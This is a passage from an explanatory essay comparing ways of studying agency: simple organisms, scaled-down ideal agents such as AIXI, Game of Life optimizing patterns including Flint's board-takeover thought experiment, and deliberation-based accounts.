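*Agency is bugs and uncertainty* suggests that agency is often just an observer's inability to predict what something will do. A character in a video game seems clever until the player learns its routines, and people would look like automatons to Omega, the predictor in a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. If this were all there is to agency, starting from the simplest systems would be pointless, because systems transparent enough to predict would have no agency left to study. Anyone who starts there therefore needs a definition, such as Watson's, that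 allows a fully explained system to have agency.

### Clay tokens, lifts and registers

Most critics of starting from the simplest systems don't object to studying amoebas, only to the stronger claim that nobody can understand human agency without understanding the amoeba's. They compare this claim to saying that nobody can understand digital addition without understanding the clay tokens that accountants used in ancient Mesopotamia. We can learn addition by counting everyday things, and most facts about the tokens are irrelevant to it, though the tokens may help to explain how people came to add.

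Supporters reply that we already understand addition but not agency. If we knew nothing about addition and had only a board of blinking lights to study, a tray of clay tokens might help a great deal. This is a fair reply, but someone who didn't know what addition is wouldn't know to ignore the shapes of the tokens, and might spend years classifying them. Critics worry that studying amoebas without a guiding concept would likewise teach us many details about amoebas and nothing about agency. Comparing very different systems, such as tokens, an abacus and an electronic circuit, reduces this risk because it rules out features they don't share, such as being made of clay.

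Supporters of starting with the simplest systems also point out that complex machines use the same principles as simpler ones that do the same job. For example, anyone who fully understands a lift must understand ropes and pulleys. But this doesn't show that we have to study pulleys first. The example also depends on the pulley being part of the lift, whereas electronic circuits contain no clay tokens, even though both can be used for counting. The amoeba could be like the pulley or like the clay token. Some human white blood cells crawl towards chemicals much as amoebas do, but people don't choose careers by the same process. The lift analogy assumes that amoebas and deliberating people share the principles that matter, which is what the two sides disagree about.

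A more serious objection is that a system can be simpler than a person and still be harder to understand *as an agent*. A program for addition might tell us to add each column of digits and carry what is left over. A processor can do the same job in a way that is much harder to recognise. Suppose we can see only two of its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on, while it adds 6 and 3:

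6 and 3 → 5 and 4 → 1 and 8 → 9 and 0

A processor can add two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with two others, their binary sum without carrying and the carries. If we know about addition, we can notice that every pair has the same total, but otherwise the numbers seem to change for no reason. An amoeba may be similarly hard to understand, because natural selection has had a very long time to make it efficient and no reason to make it easy to read, whereas people sometimes write their reasoning down.

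John Wentworth, who criticised the good regulator theorem under the name johnswentworth, met this difficulty with *E. coli*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he compares models of the bacterium to the inside of a neural network, because both are huge and hard to interpret. The cell seems to be doing what agents do, but he knows of no good way to work out from the equations what it is trying to do. The circuit that steers the cell is easier to interpret, since two equations are enough to show that its methyl groups act as a memory, though it helps that we already know what the circuit is for.

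Critics also suggest that agency may appear only above some level of complexity that amoebas haven't reached. They ask why electrons wouldn't count as agents if amoebas do. Barzegar and colleagues do count electrons, but most supporters of starting from simple systems can give a better answer, which is that we have to study systems on both sides of any threshold to find it. One candidate for the threshold is the OODA loop, a term from military theory for a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This is hard to apply to simple systems. A thermostat observes and acts, but we can't say whether it decides anything without first settling whether such simple systems have agency.

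Studying amoebas could be useful even if they turned out not to be agents. They lack some abilities that people have, such as making logical inferences and learning from imagined outcomes. If we knew exactly what kept amoebas from being intelligent agents, we would know one thing that people must have. Many critics would accept this reason for studying amoebas, but it treats the amoeba as a contrast to a person instead of a simple version of one.

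### Scaling down an ideal agent

Researchers who start from ideal agents have a mathematical theory to work with. Its best-known example is AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment it could be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any of the worlds it reasons about. It has to be outside its world, like a person playing a video game. Many theories of rational agency make similar assumptions, including that the agent is larger than its environment. A real agent is smaller than its world and is made of the same material.

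No mechanism could produce AIXI, so it can't be used to show that agency is compatible with mechanism. *Embedded Agency* contrasts AIXI with real agents but also treats it as an inspiration, because we can understand clearly how AIXI works and would like to understand real agents equally well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has devoted much of its research to bringing such ideals closer to reality. One result is the logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A computer could run it in principle, but would need an impractical amount of computing power. This approach makes more sense for AI than for biology, because a superintelligent machine may be closer to an ideal agent than an amoeba is. Some people who follow the field think progress later slowed and researchers became more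 interested in simple physical systems.

The promise of this approach depends on whether the theory of ideal agents uses the right concepts. Researchers often justify their work by saying that we are confused about agency. *We are confused about agency* questions this phrase, because confusion suggests that we lack even the concepts to begin discussing agency, which is worse than being uncertain or ignorant. Others defend the phrase, arguing that the standard theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. If so, scaling down the standard theory would preserve its faults. AIXI's inability to exist inside its own world looks like such a fault, but it doesn't show what a better theory would be.

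### The simplest known agent and the simplest possible one

In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, whether made in a laboratory or formed at the origin of life. An amoeba is neither, since it is much more complicated than a bacterium. Even *E. coli*, with its thousands of genes, probably has far more parts than agency requires.

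This distinction limits the objection about registers. The simplest known agents evolved, so they may be as hard to read as the processor, but the simplest possible agent would have only the organisation that agency needs and might be as clear as the written program. This seems a good reason to build agents instead of studying natural ones, but Moreno argues that we also need to study how living things came to be agents, both to understand paradoxical cases and to learn how to make artificial agents. The oil droplets that carry their own fuel seem to be a paradoxical case. They come close to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which could mean either that agency needs very little or that the definition is too weak. Comparing the droplets with bacteria can help us decide which.

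### Agents in the Game of Life

Researchers can also simplify the world around the agent. Conway's Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Vika and Kumar use this world to make Flint's definition of an optimizing system more precise. They start by matching his examples to patterns in the game.

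| Flint's example | Pattern in Life | Behaviour of the pattern | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | Stays still, but a collision can easily destroy it | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider | Travels diagonally and doesn't return to its path after a disturbance | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders that hit it and returns to its own shape | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Looks for other patterns to destroy | Yes |

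Life has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, since both consist of cells. Vika and Kumar therefore write c(p) for the board we get by placing a pattern p in surroundings c. They call p robust for a set of target states P, within a collection of surroundings C, if

for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a state in P

For an eater, C could contain all boards with nothing but gliders heading towards it, and P could be the single state in which only the eater remains. The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more the pattern seems like an optimizing system. Disturbances can also arise within the game, such as a glider that will hit the pattern 100 steps later.

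The definition turned out to be too permissive. A live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so if we place a block on the board and scatter single live cells far from it and from each other, they all die and leave the block unchanged. The block is therefore robust in infinitely many surroundings, although the table lists it as a non-optimizing system. Vika and Kumar originally thought this kind of robustness made the empty board an optimizing system, but corrected their essay when they realised it would make every finite pattern one too.

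We could exclude the block by asking what would happen without it. The single cells would die anyway, but the gliders would keep going if there were no eater. Watson's measure relies on a similar comparison. A harder problem is how to measure the sizes of C and P, which we need to do to say how robust a pattern is. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers several ways of measuring them but finds none that is clearly right.

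Vika and Kumar also define a pattern as retargetable if small changes to it would make it robust for different targets. For example, we can aim a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, at any quarter of the board by rotating it. They suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because surroundings that can make the small change can also change the target. Similarly, if a thermostat's dial turns easily, a child could change the temperature it maintains.

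Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asks whether we could design a small region that would take control of a huge board. The rest starts at random, and our region has to turn the whole board into a pattern we have chosen, such as a giant smiley face, for nearly all random starts. Flint hypothesizes that only something like an AI could do this.

The random area soon settles into "ash", small patterns that stay still or repeat. In the discussion of Flint's essay, Oscar Cunningham addresses part of the problem by estimating whether the area would also contain rivals to our region. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place, so we can expect to find it somewhere in an area of A cells if n is less than log₂ A. In a square 10⁶⁰ cells wide, A is 10¹²⁰ and the limit is about 398 cells, or roughly a 20 by 20 square, which is almost certainly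 too small for an intelligent rival.

Clearing the ash is harder. Cunningham fired gliders at it along twenty neighbouring lanes, hoping to cut a path, but the collisions created more ash. Another commenter got the same result and guessed that no fully general cleaner was possible. Dave Greene later reported that experiments by Life enthusiasts, the latest from October 2021, had made a workable cleaner look much more likely. These experiments tested the guess more directly than anyone could have on a living cell.

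However, a cleaner might not need to be intelligent. The commenter itaibn0 distinguishes the intelligence needed to design a pattern (outer) from the intelligence the pattern shows in responding to new situations (inner). Because ash is much the same everywhere, one fixed strategy could work across the board. As with the thermostat, the designers would have done most of the adapting. Flint replies that if unintelligent machines could take control of our universe, he would rather study them than AI, but he doubts that they could.

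Life also differs from our universe in ways that may matter for agency. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, notes that our physics is reversible and conserves energy. In Life, an empty board and a board with one live cell both lead to an empty board, so a cell can vanish without a trace. In our world, tidying one place means moving the disorder elsewhere, which takes fuel. So a theory based on Life could miss the need for food, which is central to autonomy theorists' account of bacteria. Cunningham suggests a similar game called Critters, whose rules are reversible. A pattern that copied itself in Critters would need a source of food.

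### Deliberation as the target

Adlam and colleagues start with the kind of agency that people show when they make everyday decisions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. For each action, the person considers how likely each outcome is and how good it would be:

expected utility = sum of (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

Suppose the chance of rain is 80 per cent, the exercise is worth 5, and getting wet is worth −10. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5, or −3. If the bus has a higher expected utility, the person should take it. Adlam and colleagues accept that people seldom calculate like this and aren't perfectly rational, but they think the model roughly captures the form of many decisions.

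Adlam and colleagues know that other researchers use the word "agent" more broadly. In Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, the scale runs from the thermostat to a robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been, then a robot taxi that looks for a route to arrive on time, and then one that also weighs cost and comfort. Levin has argued that even a traumatic memory can be an agent, because it maintains itself despite a person's efforts to suppress it. Adlam and colleagues accept that different fields may need different concepts. They set thermostats, cells and memories aside because they want to test quantum theories of mind and free will, which are meant to explain the agency of people.

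To support their choice, Adlam and colleagues cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when their options led to different outcomes. These experiments show when people *feel* like agents, which may not be when they are agents. A better argument is that acting well in varied conditions requires modelling in practice. An agent could in principle look up every decision in a table, but if its decisions depended on 30 yes-or-no facts about the weather, the buses and its plans, the table would need more than a billion entries. Adlam and colleagues also cite a proof by Richens and others that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must contain an accurate predictive model.

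That proof also matters to people who start from the simplest systems, because it suggests why simple responses stop being enough as tasks become more varied. It doesn't show whether the change is gradual or sudden, and having a model doesn't guarantee that a system uses it to compare actions.

Starting with deliberation doesn't make agency any less compatible with mechanism. Deliberation doesn't require AIXI's unlimited computation, which no mechanism could supply. Adlam and colleagues' argument about copying quantum states shows that a demanding definition can lead to definite conclusions about which physical systems could be agents.

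### What would count as failure

The two approaches mostly answer different questions. We can explain how deliberation works without deciding whether an amoeba is an agent, and we can explain how a droplet keeps itself going without knowing how people deliberate. The approaches conflict only when supporters of one claim that the other can't succeed without it. Adlam and colleagues' result counts against the claim that we have to understand amoebas first, since it concerns agency like ours and they reached it without studying amoebas.

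Starting from the simplest systems would fail if the resulting concepts were no use for more complex ones. If researchers had precise definitions for eaters and Hopfield networks but had to abandon them as soon as they studied animals that plan, they would have learned about eaters and networks, but not about agency. DiFrisco and Gawne believe that something similar has already happened in evolutionary biology, and they subtitled *Biological agency* "a concept without a research program". Even if they are right, the concept could still be useful for studying simulated networks, but its supporters would have to show that it is.

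Scaling down ideal agents would fail if every version still needed more computing power than its world could contain, or if the versions that did fit had lost everything that made the ideal worth studying. For example, AIXI reduced to a few fixed responses would be a thermostat, which we can understand without AIXI.

A sharp threshold wouldn't make either approach useless, but it would be a problem for anyone who attributes a very small amount of agency to a ball, because whatever they were measuring below the threshold would have to be something other than agency.

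Some of the most useful work combines the two approaches. Biehl and Virgo, for example, took their standard for a rational decision from the theory of ideal agents and asked which machines meet it. Simple machines make it easy to see where the standard is too permissive.
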